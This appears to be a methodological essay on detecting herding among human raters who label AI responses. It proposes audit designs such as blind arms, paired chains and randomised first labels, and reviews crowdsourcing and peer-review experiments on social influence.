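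*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* proves that the probability of a sequence of draws from the urn depends only on how many of each colour it contains, not on their order. Bruno de Finetti's theorem then implies that the urn is equivalent to independent draws with a hidden, randomly chosen share of each colour. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) points out that the urn began as a model of contagion, whereas Bayesian statisticians use it to describe an observer learning about a fixed quantity. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) shows that both interpretations give the same rule for predicting the next draw. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the probability that the next label is A, after k A's in n labels, is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This rule can describe herding, with raters leaning towards the majority, or differences between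 items, with an analyst learning about the item from its labels. No statistical method can choose between these explanations from the labels alone, because both give every sequence of labels the same probability.

The urn is a special case, and the same survey calls its indifference to order "a stroke of luck". Most kinds of copying leave some pattern in the order of the labels. For example, C(t) falls along the chain when raters copy one random earlier label half the time, but stays flat for blind raters in random order. However, C(t) can also fall without copying, if raters who work close together in time resemble each other more than raters who work weeks apart, and it can stay flat when raters do copy, as it does in the urn.

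*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010) uses the example of two friends, Joey and Ian, who both jump off a bridge. Perhaps Joey inspired Ian, or perhaps they became friends because both enjoy thrills, and each would have jumped anyway. Without assumptions about the hidden trait, observation alone can't separate the two explanations. An intervention can, because if Joey's example matters, restraining Joey will tend to keep Ian on the bridge. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) adds that outcomes observed at a single time can't show who influenced whom. A reliable order of labels settles the direction, since a rater can't copy a label that doesn't exist yet, but the item remains a common cause of the labels.

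### How to code the labels

The original experiments avoided the false positive through the way they coded and grouped the answers. In the urn task, a computer chose the correct urn at random for each chain, and Hino and colleagues coded each guess as right or wrong. Every chain with clues of accuracy q then has the same blind share, q, so Var(p) is zero. If they had coded the guesses as "urn A" or "urn B", the blind share of A would have been q on half the chains and 1 − q on the other half. C(t) would then have been (2q − 1)² without any copying. That is only 0.01 for clues of 5/9 but 0.60 for clues of 8/9, so the easiest task would have looked the most prone to cascades. (Swapping the two labels on every chain leaves C(t) unchanged, but swapping them on some chains does not.)

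Coding by correctness isn't enough for a quiz, because some questions are harder than others. Mori and colleagues therefore also grouped the questions by blind accuracy. This worked fairly well. In the 2011 quiz, they found a correlation of 0.82 between the blind accuracies of two separate groups of 52 students on the same questions. From that and the published spread of accuracies, one can estimate that pooling all the questions would have produced a C(t) of about 0.1 from blind answers alone. Grouping the questions cuts this to about 0.02, too little to explain the limit values for the hard questions. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that some variation remains within each group of questions.

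Both remedies are hard to apply to preference labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that annotators differ from one another and that samples have no true label to score them against. Grouping items by blind share doesn't require a true label, but it does require dozens of blind raters per item. With five raters, a share of 50% has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so every group would contain items whose underlying shares differ widely.

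Where no answer is right, a weaker substitute for correctness is popularity among people who aren't swayed by a majority. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, reanalysed experiments on political preferences, matters of taste and matters of fact. They call an option "inherently less appealing" if people are less likely to choose it when both options are equally popular so far. They call a process self-correcting if the less appealing option never ends up with a lasting majority. An auditor of preference labels can do something similar by coding 1 for the response that most blind raters prefer, although the chain would then be correcting towards popular taste rather than truth.

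Coding labels by the blind favourite also reduces the false positive, but doesn't remove it. If item shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this coding folds them into the range from 0.5 to 1, and C(t) for blind raters drops from 1/3 to 1/9. The blind raters who determine the code must not be the ones under test. Suppose three blind raters choose their labels by coin toss, and the analyst codes each label by whether it matches the majority of the three. When the first label is in the minority, the second must be in the majority. C(1) is then −1/3, which is low enough to hide a good deal of copying.

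In any audit, labels should be coded by which response the rater chose, not by its position on the screen. If the software shuffles left and right for each rater, "left" can refer to different responses for different raters. For safety grades, 1 can stand for "unsafe". Graded scales don't need to be split into two categories, since the covariance formula also works on numbers from −3 to 3. C(t) then measures how many points higher a later rating is, on average, for each extra point in the first rating.

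A more general solution is to collect labels so that the item shares cancel out, which doesn't require an accurate estimate of any single item's share. No published study appears to have applied C(t) to labels collected for training AI, so using it to audit raters is a proposal, although each of the three designs below borrows from past experiments.

### A blind arm

The simplest design adds one blind label per item. The auditor draws a random sample of items and leaves their chains as they are. For each item, another rater, drawn at random from the same pool and working over the same period, labels it without seeing any earlier label. The first rater in the chain saw nothing either, so the first label and the extra one form a blind pair. The auditor calculates the first rater's correlation with rater t+1, then the first rater's correlation with the blind rater, and subtracts:

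excess correlation = C_seen(t) − C_blind = Cov(X(1), X(t+1) − X_blind) / Var(X(1))

Suppose A has an item share of 70% on half the items and 30% on the rest, and the second rater copies the first 30% of the time. C_blind is 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16. C_seen(1) is 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.3 = 0.41, so the excess correlation is 0.25. This is lower than the copying rate of 0.3 because copying can only add to the 84% of the variation that the items don't explain. Dividing 0.25 by 0.84 recovers the copying rate.

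In this example, comparing with the blind arm measures only the first label's influence, but such a comparison often includes another effect. People who follow a majority make popular labels more popular, which increases the differences between items. Suppose that, on the same items, 20% of raters always side with the majority so far and the others judge alone. In a long chain, the majority ends up on the side that most independent raters favour, so the share of A settles at 76% on the first half of the items (all of the 20%, plus 70% of the rest) and at 24% on the other half. By then the first label no longer affects anyone, but it still indicates which kind of item this is, and the two kinds now differ more in their share of A. C_seen is 0.2 × 0.26 / 0.25 = 0.21, and subtracting the blind 0.16 leaves an excess of 0.05 that remains however long the chain gets.

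That 0.05 is a real effect of showing labels, since later raters chose A because earlier ones had. An auditor measuring how the interface affects the data should count it, but it isn't evidence that an unlucky first label can lock a chain of raters into that choice.

Variants of this design are common. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people download songs with or without knowing what earlier participants had chosen. In AI, *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a small relabelling of pairs from Anthropic's public preference data. The researchers shuffled and anonymised the responses so that annotators wouldn't know the original labels. They were looking for labels that favoured long or flattering answers, not for herding, and some of them served as annotators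 themselves, but a blind arm could use the same procedure.

The quiz experiments collected blind labels more easily, by having each student answer alone before seeing the totals. An audit of raters should use different people for the blind labels and the labels given after seeing an earlier one. Someone who has just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, whereas a rater in an ordinary chain sees the earlier label before forming a view. The sequence of questions also matters. Mori and colleagues found that students who first saw the choices of one predecessor, then five, eleven and so on, followed the full totals more cautiously than students who went straight from no information to the totals.

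### Two separate chains

A second chain on the same item makes it possible to remove the amplified differences along with the original ones.

1. For each item, assign raters at random to chain a or chain b. Nobody works in both.
2. Let raters see earlier labels from their own chain only.
3. Calculate the within-chain covariance W(t), between the first label in a chain and label t+1 in the same chain.
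4. Calculate the cross-chain covariance B(t), between the first label in one chain and label t+1 in the other, and average the two directions.
5. Subtract, and divide by the variance of the first label:

excess correlation = (W(t) − B(t)) / Var(X(1))

Raters in chain b can't see the first label of chain a, so any association between that label and chain b's labels must come from the item. B(t) includes amplification, because later raters in chain b also follow earlier raters in that chain. Subtracting B(t) from W(t) leaves the average, over items, of how strongly the first label influences later raters on that item. In the example with 20% majority followers, W(t) and B(t) both settle at 0.052, so the excess is zero.

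There is an easier way to see what the subtraction does. Items on which the two first raters agree contribute nothing to it, since both chains started in the same way. All the information comes from the items on which they disagreed. On those, one chain began with A and the other with B, and the auditor can simply compare them:

effect of the first label = P(later rater chooses A, in the chain that began with A) − P(later rater chooses A, in the chain that began with B)

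This equals the excess correlation after the same rescaling as before. In the example where the second rater copies 30% of the time, it is 0.3. Another advantage is that it no longer depends on coding, so swapping A and B on some of the items doesn't change it.

The quiz data already have this structure, since two groups answered the same questions. Mori and colleagues wanted the second group partly to get more chains and partly to check their estimates of how many people knew each answer, and they deposited the full sequences with their 2012 paper. Anyone could take the questions on which the two groups' first students gave different answers and measure how far apart the groups ended. With 120 questions the result would be imprecise, but it would test the method on real people without collecting new data.

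With this design, a working pipeline must collect two chains instead of the usual one. The design also removes only effects that the two chains share. If one team of raters fills chain a and another fills chain b, any effect specific to one team adds to W(t) but not to B(t), so it looks like herding.

### A random first label

The most direct approach is to change the first label and see whether later choices change. An auditor could invent the label that the next rater sees, choosing A or B at random. That would answer the question, but it would require lying to raters and would feed false information into labels that a developer may want to train on. There is also a way to run this test without lying to raters.

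1. Have two raters label each item blind.
2. Set aside the items on which they agree, and keep those on which they disagree.
3. On each of those, choose one of the two labels at random and show it to the next rater as an earlier rater's choice, which it is. Keep the other label hidden.
4. Compare the next rater's choices, or those of anyone further down the chain:

effect of the first label = P(chooses A | shown A) − P(chooses A | shown B)

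No subtraction is necessary, because the displayed label was chosen at random and the two sets of items have the same mixture of item shares. If a pipeline already assigns two blind raters to "slot one" and "slot two" at random and always displays slot one, its displayed labels are already random, so its old records may be enough for this test.

The method works only on items where two blind raters disagree. If blind raters agree on 75% of items, the auditor must collect two labels on each of four items, on average, to get one that qualifies. Two blind raters disagree on an item with probability 2p(1 − p), so the sample leans towards items with p near one half. This restriction is less of a drawback than it seems, because the comparison of two chains gives items exactly the same weights. The two designs therefore estimate the same quantity, and the auditor can check one against the other.

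Raters must not learn that the labels they see come from contested items. If they saw only such labels, they would notice that the labels match their own view about half the time and would sensibly stop paying attention to them. The auditor should therefore mix the contested items into an ordinary stream in which other raters agree with most of the labels shown. The auditor can truthfully tell raters in the instructions that an earlier label is one person's view and that others may have judged differently.

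Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) used the same idea in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*. They studied 1,544 borderline papers that had received different scores from their reviewers at the machine learning conference ICML 2020. For 755 papers chosen at random, the organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and then invited the most negative one to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Because they asked both reviewers each time, the same people took part and only who went first changed.

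The requests worked, as opening reviewers had given an average of 4.03 out of 6 in one group and 2.76 in the other. But the conference accepted 21% of the papers where the positive reviewer was to go first and 25% of the rest. Chance could explain this difference, and herding would have pushed it in the opposite direction. Stelmakh and colleagues contrast this with older studies in which the first proposal did predict a group's decision. In two of those, people chose whether to speak first, so the first speakers may have been the most assertive. A labelling queue could have the same problem if the fastest or most experienced raters always get to an item first.

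This result doesn't show that raters are immune to herding. The reviewers had submitted their own reviews before the discussion began, and they could read everyone else's. A rater who sees a label before forming any opinion is more easily influenced. Labelling software has an advantage over a conference because it controls what raters see. The organisers could only ask a particular reviewer to open the discussion, and that reviewer did so a little over half the time.

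The estimates for the example items (half with a share of 70%, half with 30%) differ as follows.

| What raters do | Raw C(t) | Excess, blind arm | Excess, two chains | Effect, random first label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judge blind | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second rater copies the first 30% of the time | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 20% follow the majority, long chain | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

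A blind arm is the natural way to test whether an interface changes the labels at all, since it needs only one more label per item. The other two designs are better for testing whether the first choice keeps its influence, which is the question the laboratory test was designed to answer. Randomising the display requires the fewest assumptions, if the software can do it.

### What the logs need to hold

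All three designs depend on knowing which labels each rater saw and when. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) explains that dependence from contagion has a structure that researchers can sometimes exploit, while dependence from hidden traits does not. Here, a label can influence only the raters who saw it, but an auditor can use that fact only if the software recorded what each rater saw.

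The order of submission isn't enough to establish whether a rater saw an earlier label. If the second rater opened an item before the first one submitted, the second label may be blind. The log must therefore record when each rater opened the item and when they submitted their label. It must also record what was on the screen, because a single label, a running total, a name or a written reason could each have a different effect, and some interfaces show earlier labels only if the rater clicks on them.

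The log should keep every version of a label with its time, because raters may edit their labels after seeing later ones. Suppose the first rater chooses A, sees that two later raters chose B, and changes the label to B. If the database keeps only the final version, C(t) will count the agreement as the first rater's influence on the later raters, even though the first rater copied them.

Each label should be stored with a code for the rater, the team, and the version of the guidelines in force. The rater codes let the auditor confirm that nobody worked in both chains. The rules for assigning work also matter, because some pipelines ask for a third label only when the first two disagree. In those pipelines, the first two labels on a three-label item always differ, so C(1) is −1 regardless of which labels the raters saw.

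Outsiders can rarely get such records. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often justify their annotation choices only partly or not at all. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) says that available datasets often include times but don't reliably identify raters, and often lack detailed records of how tasks were routed. A developer or its labelling vendor would therefore have to run most of these audits.

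### Raters who agree without seeing each other's labels

Labels can be dependent even when raters don't see earlier ones. Suppose two teams label the same kind of item, and one team's trainer has taught it to favour longer answers. On each item, the longer response gets 70% of the labels from that team and 30% from the other. If one team, picked at random, handles all the labels on an item, C(t) stays at 0.16 however long the chain runs. The labels are independent given both the item and the team, but not given the item alone, because each label is evidence of which team is labelling.

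This is a problem if the labels are supposed to represent raters in general, because five labels from one team provide less information about them than one label from each of five teams. It is fine if the developer wants that team's judgement.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out the most detailed version of this concern. They suggest that raters under sustained stress, for example after long exposure to disturbing material, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of content would drift together. They separate two consequences. If a fifth of the labels come from raters in such a state, and the state makes them 15 points likelier to prefer a certain kind of response, the overall preference moves by 3 points, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the shift. This is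 true even if the raters are independent. Correlation between raters is an additional cost, which they calculate with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of raters, n is the number in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of raters is about 48. These values are illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation among raters who produce preference labels, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to audit it, but has no results so far. It is the closest published work to a herding audit, but it looks for drift over time and shifts shared across raters, not for the influence of earlier labels shown on screen.

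Shared conditions can also look like herding that fades. *Social Learning with Correlated Information* (Awaya and Krishna, 2026) models people whose information sometimes comes from the same source as the previous person's, as when investors read the same newsletters. Two raters who check a claim on the same day may find the same mistaken web page. If each rater has the same source as the previous rater with probability r, and all of them follow their source without seeing earlier labels, C(t) is r^t. If r is 0.5, the second, third and fourth raters' labels would have correlations of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 with the first rater's, much as if the raters were copying.

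Awaya and Krishna show that when people see earlier choices and know their information overlaps, they need a longer run of identical choices before they abandon their own evidence. Their choices can therefore be less alike than those of people with independent information. Awaya and Krishna also prove that any finite sequence of choices is consistent with rational behaviour for some degree of overlap, so an auditor can't rule herding in or out by asking whether rational people would have produced the sequence.

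Randomizing the first label separates the two causes most cleanly. Raters who were shown A and raters who were shown B come from the same teams and work under the same conditions, so shared training can't produce a difference between them. The blind arm and the two chains rule out shared training only if the staffing is balanced. In the two-team example, the whole 0.16 would still look like herding if the blind rater were drawn from either team at random, or if each of the two chains were staffed by one randomly chosen team. Drawing every rater at random from both teams removes this apparent herding.

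An auditor needs only blind labels to measure the effect of shared conditions separately. Without such an effect, pairs of raters from the same team should agree no more often than pairs from different teams on the same items. If they agree more often, the extra agreement does not come from seeing earlier labels, and hiding those labels won't remove it.

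## How strongly people follow labels they are shown

No published experiment appears to have shown raters another person's choice between two AI responses and measured how often they followed it. In the most similar experiment, people were 18 percentage points more likely to pick an answer when it was marked "most popular" than when the other answer was. Experiments with AI suggestions have found larger effects, and a trial with expert reviewers found none. An audit that can detect only a 30-point effect, the copying rate in the earlier examples, would probably be too small, so it is safer to plan for a 10-point effect.

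### Crowd workers who see earlier votes

For *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker read a search topic and a document and marked the document as relevant or not, a task much like grading a single response. Workers who saw only the topic and the document agreed with expert labels about 80% of the time. In the "bandwagon" version of the task, each button also showed how many earlier workers had chosen that label.

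Eickhoff first showed workers made-up counts. For each of 300 pairs of topic and document, half of them relevant, workers read how many of 10 earlier workers had supposedly called the document relevant. The higher the number, the more often they called it relevant too, whether or not it was. High counts had a somewhat larger effect than low ones, and counts of 4 to 6 had no considerable effect. In the Hokkaido quiz, by contrast, people who didn't know the answer responded strongly even to small majorities. If raters of AI responses behave more like Eickhoff's workers, an evenly split chain is less likely to shift toward one label by chance.

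Accuracy fell from 80% to 76% when people saw real counts. In a larger run on 4,500 pairs, accuracy was 69% with the counts and 79% without them. The drop ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across the nine sets of topics and was not statistically significant in three of them.

Eickhoff attributes the fall in accuracy to later workers following early wrong votes, but this is probably only part of the explanation. A worker who copies a randomly chosen earlier vote is right as often as the person who cast it, so this kind of copying doesn't change the average accuracy of individual labels. Following the majority usually raises accuracy, as long as most people are right. The fall suggests that workers also read less carefully once they could see other people's choices, or that they followed wrong votes more readily than right ones.

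One of Eickhoff's comparisons serves as a blind control. When workers couldn't see earlier votes, their agreement with the existing majority still rose gently as votes accumulated, reflecting how clear-cut each document was. Agreement on the same documents rose sharply when the votes were visible.

Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, later turned such findings into 12 questions for people who design crowd tasks. One is whether workers get any idea of how others judged the item. The team also reviewed three years of papers from HCOMP, a conference on crowd work, and found that cognitive biases could have affected the vast majority of the studies, but researchers rarely assessed or reported them.

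### One of two answers, marked as popular

Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, came close to randomising the first label. They asked people ten questions with objective answers, such as how many dots a picture contained, and offered two answers to each, one above the other in random order. The 586 people in the control group knew nothing about the order and chose the top answer 52% of the time. Another 587 people read that the top answer was the most popular, although its position was random, and chose it 59% of the time.

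People choose the marked answer 59% of the time and the unmarked one 41% of the time, so moving the mark from one answer to the other changes an answer's chance of being chosen by 18 points on average. The same calculation for the control group gives 4 points for position alone. If the two effects add up, the claim of popularity accounts for the remaining 14 points, twice the 7-point difference.

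People may not be following the labels they are shown. Burghardt and colleagues think that a claim of popularity mainly strengthens people's habit of picking whatever comes first. They cite an earlier experiment in which social influence had no additional effect once the researchers controlled for position. In their own experiment the popular answer was always on top, so the data can't separate the effect of popularity from the effect of position. Labelling software could separate them by shuffling the two responses and displaying the earlier label next to the response it belongs to.

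The effect on raters could be larger or smaller than 14 to 18 points. The figure is probably inflated because participants earned a flat 50 cents and read a claim about a crowd, which is stronger evidence than one colleague's label. But participants were estimating the number of dots in a picture, which has a definite answer, so they had more reason to resist than a rater who can't decide between two polite replies.

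Burghardt and colleagues also fitted the choices with a model in which people sometimes answer at random, sometimes take the top answer regardless, and otherwise pick the answer closer to their own guess. The researchers then simulated a site that ranks answers by popularity. The better answer was sure to reach the top only if it was better by more than a critical amount. When the two answers were closer in quality, small early differences in popularity could decide the outcome, much as they do when a response function crosses the diagonal three times.

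### Running totals on websites

Forum votes are further from paid labelling, because people decide for themselves what to read and whether to vote. To study this kind of voting, Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, asked people to recommend stories from a list of 100 science articles. Some versions showed how many votes each story had so far. After adjusting for content and position in the list, Hogg and Lerman found that stories with the highest counts received about twice as many votes as those with the lowest. The corresponding ratios were three for the content's appeal and four for position.

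Among people who opened a story to read it, 66% voted for it when the counts were visible, against 50% when they weren't. Hogg and Lerman conclude that the counts changed people's preferences. But the share was 65% even for stories with counts below the median, and a wish to follow the crowd doesn't explain why people would vote more for those. The difference between stories with high counts (75%) and low counts (65%) is a better measure of how much people follow the counts, although popular stories may also have been more interesting to start with.

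Votes reflected the appeal of the stories about as well with visible counts as without. Separate groups of users who started from zero votes also agreed with each other about as much with counts as without them. In one version of the list, the correlation between two such groups was 0.63 with counts and 0.78 without, but Hogg and Lerman found no significant difference overall. They had previously shown that the order of a list alone could produce much of the unpredictability that others, including the song-download researchers, had attributed to social influence.

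People also finished about 20% sooner when counts were visible, and those who opened any stories opened 2.5 on average, compared with 4.3 when counts were hidden. Hogg and Lerman consider this a gain in efficiency. That is true for a news site, but a developer who pays several people to read the same response wants each of them to read it.

The largest field experiment came a year earlier. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a social news site to give randomly selected comments an artificial positive or negative vote. The study covered 101,281 comments, according to UPI (2013). A single positive vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. These increases are relative, so if 10% of viewers would have voted for a comment anyway, a 32% increase would raise that share by about 3 points, to 13.2%.

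In his own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) writes that seeing earlier ratings creates "path dependence", meaning that a final rating depends on the early ones. The 25% rise in final ratings is good evidence for this on a real website. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the artificial votes changed how many people voted as well as what they thought, whereas a rater has to label every item in the queue.

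An artificial negative vote did not have the opposite effect. It did attract more negative votes, Aral told MIT News, but additional positive votes outweighed them. If paid raters behaved the same way, a mistaken "safe" would spread more easily than a mistaken "unsafe". They may not, because users who defend a comment could have motives that paid raters lack.

### Views formed before the votes appear

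In *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021), people in groups of 20 first answered a two-choice question on their own, such as whether more or fewer than 60% of Americans think that science and technology improve their lives. They then saw how the others had voted and answered again, with pay that depended on accuracy. On average, the share of correct answers rose by 9.3 percentage points in the 33 groups where the majority was correct at first, and fell by 6.3 points in the 26 where it was wrong.

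This happens because people in the majority rarely switch, so most people who switch are joining the majority. People who had been wrong changed their answers more often than people who had been right (21% against 13%), but not often enough to correct the groups with a wrong majority.

Across all 59 groups, accuracy rose by about 2 points, so seeing the votes did not reduce accuracy on average. But it made the size of the majority a less reliable measure of confidence. In one group, the majority for the wrong answer grew from 53% to 74%. Someone who saw only the second vote would have mistaken a nearly even split for clear agreement.

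The best null result comes from peer review. Stelmakh and colleagues randomised which reviewer they asked to open the discussion of a conference paper, and found no herding towards that reviewer's view in acceptance rates. When they asked the most positive reviewer to begin, the 95% confidence interval ran from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances to 1 point more. The request changed who opened the discussion on only about 44% of papers, but even after scaling up for this, the interval's upper limit for a herding effect is only about 2 points. The effect could be larger on papers that were truly undecided, since area chairs later classed only 30% of the papers in the trial as borderline.

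The reviewers did influence one another. Those who opened a discussion moved their scores towards the average, and the spread of scores shrank by about a fifth. But the spread shrank equally in both groups of papers, and the average score barely changed in either. People can therefore converge without giving extra weight to whoever speaks first.

Raters can converge without their labels improving. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion made paired reviewers agree more with each other, but not with reviewers from other pairs. Two separate chains of raters would show the same pattern if the raters were following each other rather than approaching a common standard.

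### Labels from an AI

In recent experiments, people more often see a label from an AI than labels from other people. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers tag quotations from community conversations, mostly about COVID vaccination, with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people tagged each quotation. Some worked blind, while others saw tags suggested by GPT-4. In the main dataset, a majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's tags when working blind and 81% to 87% when shown them. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, with the highest figure when the interface had already highlighted the suggested tags.

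Majority votes exaggerate how much individual annotators changed their behaviour. The shares of suggestions chosen by at least three, at least four and all five annotators put bounds on how often a single annotator chose them. A single annotator chose the suggestion between 30% and 54% of the time without seeing it, and between 65% and 78% of the time when it was visible. The individual effect is therefore probably closer to 30 percentage points than to 45.

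Not all of this is deference, since a suggestion can remind annotators of a theme they had overlooked among the 20. Someone choosing between two responses can't overlook an option in the same way, so suggestions may have a smaller effect there. The annotators didn't rush, and those with suggestions failed simple comprehension checks no more often than those without. But the suggestions did change the results, with "Basing decisions on data" going from one of the rarest themes, on 4 quotations, to a common one, on 19.

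Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks closer to safety grading, such as spotting deceptive statements and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short justification. Shi and colleagues scored the most common answer of three raters on each item. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. However, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 points on items that it got right.

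We can use these figures for a rough version of the blind-arm calculation, treating the AI's answer as the first label and coding correct answers as 1. Without help, the human panels were right on 76% of the items that Sonnet got right and 37% of those it got wrong, a gap of 0.40 that reflects only differences between items. When the panels could see the candidates, the gap was 0.63, so the excess correlation is about 0.23. Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons between conditions are observational, so this is not a clean causal estimate. It also describes panels of three, and single raters may have been influenced less.

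The most worrying result for safety grades is that raters classified 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans correctly without help but only 81.2% with the candidate answers. Their accuracy on safe plans improved. A visible label can therefore make raters miss more dangerous cases even when average accuracy stays the same.

Deference to the AI's top-ranked answer doesn't fully explain these errors. Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid the AI's confidence, so raters didn't know which answer it ranked first. When that answer was wrong but the list also included a correct one, raters who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time on a test about deception and 16% on a test about values. The justifications for the wrong answers were probably convincing in themselves.

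People may also be slow to learn how much to trust the labels they see. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked an AI's labels on ten tables of emissions data. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables made no difference to how they labelled the other seven. Annotators with a more favourable view of AI missed more of its errors. If raters treat colleagues' labels similarly, seeing a few bad labels early in a shift won't stop them from following later ones.

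### Items on which raters have no settled view

People should be easiest to sway when they have no firm view of their own. The laboratory chains fit this, since they were most likely to stay wrong when each person knew little. Eickhoff's results fit it less well, because visible votes lowered accuracy by only 1 point on the two sets of medical topics that workers found hardest. But when people are often guessing, following someone else's guess does little harm to accuracy, so workers may still have herded a lot on those topics.

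Many preference labels come from people without a settled view. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for annotators who had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, which has ratings of AI responses, the same annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such pairs (20%). One annotator scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

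In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is. The team's main figure for this dataset, 36% inconsistent, overstates how much people waver because it includes pairs of requests that differed in harmfulness. For pairs with the same meaning, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave a score of 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

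Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish two main causes of inconsistent scores. A "non-attitude" is an answer from someone who has no opinion but gives one because the task requires one. A "constructed preference" is a view formed on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They classified 44 cases in which annotators had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and attributed 57% to non-attitudes and 32% to constructed preferences. Carelessness could explain some of these cases, although the team reports that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

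Inconsistent annotators can also skew the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared annotators with themselves, not with anyone whose labels the annotators had seen, so none of this is evidence of herding. The inconsistency reflects unsettled judgement, which may make herding easier but also occurs when annotators work alone.

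Raters were similarly inconsistent when they compared two responses directly. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. When they had originally called one response only "slightly" better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%). The sample is small, but these results suggest that an earlier label would most influence slight preferences.

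*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold a choice they have just made. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice on a separate page. On a fifth of the trials, that page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. This doesn't show that they had adopted the other preference, because the page didn't show the two responses side by side, and some people defended the swapped response with reasons that fitted their original choice. Like the retests, this result concerns how weakly people hold a preference, not whether they follow others.

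Other judgements are much more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. Yet different annotators' ratings of overall similarity had a correlation of only 0.47.

Disagreement between raters is therefore a poor guide to which items earlier labels are likely to affect. An item share of 50% can mean that half the raters firmly prefer each response, or that every rater is choosing almost at random. An earlier label should sway raters far more in the second case, but one blind label from each rater can't distinguish the two. An auditor can tell them apart by having some raters judge an item twice, several days apart and without seeing any other labels. No published study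 appears to have combined such repeats with a visible label, so it remains untested whether raters who contradict themselves are also the ones who follow others.

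## Estimating the effect on short chains

Pipelines that collect several labels per item usually stop at three to five, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). Hino and colleagues conclude that studying a chain's long-run behaviour requires more than about 15 people, the point at which their students' reliance on the totals levelled off. An audit of ordinary labels should therefore report the excess correlation at each position, from the second rater to the last one the pipeline uses, and draw no conclusion about the limit value c.

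Experimenters can compare chains of the length used in practice with separate judgements. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024), half the participants worked in chains of three, in which one person marked an image and two others reviewed the marks in turn. The other half marked images separately, and a majority of three decided the result. A herding audit uses the same design but compares individual labels instead of the teams' final results.

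A developer who needs to know whether chains correct themselves would also have to run long ones. Hino and colleagues advise adding more chains rather than making each one longer. Once a chain has settled near one of its endings, further choices show little about how people react to other shares. They suggest going online to run the 1,600 chains they wanted for their easiest urn task. At 60 people per chain, that is nearly 100,000 choices.

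### The estimate and its error

C(t) is the gap between P₁ and P₀, the shares of items on which rater t+1 chose A after a first label of A and after a first label of B. If the two groups contain N₁ and N₀ items, then

standard error of C(t) = √( P₁(1 − P₁)/N₁ + P₀(1 − P₀)/N₀ )

Hino and colleagues use this formula. Mori and colleagues add one imaginary choice of each kind to both groups, which keeps the estimated shares away from 0 and 1 but pulls C(t) towards zero. With 19 chains in each group, a difference of 0.30 becomes 0.27. With hundreds of items, the adjustment has little effect.

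If half of N items start with A and later raters also choose A about half the time, each P(1 − P) is about 1/4 and each group has N/2 items. The standard error is then

√( 0.25/(N/2) + 0.25/(N/2) ) = 1/√N

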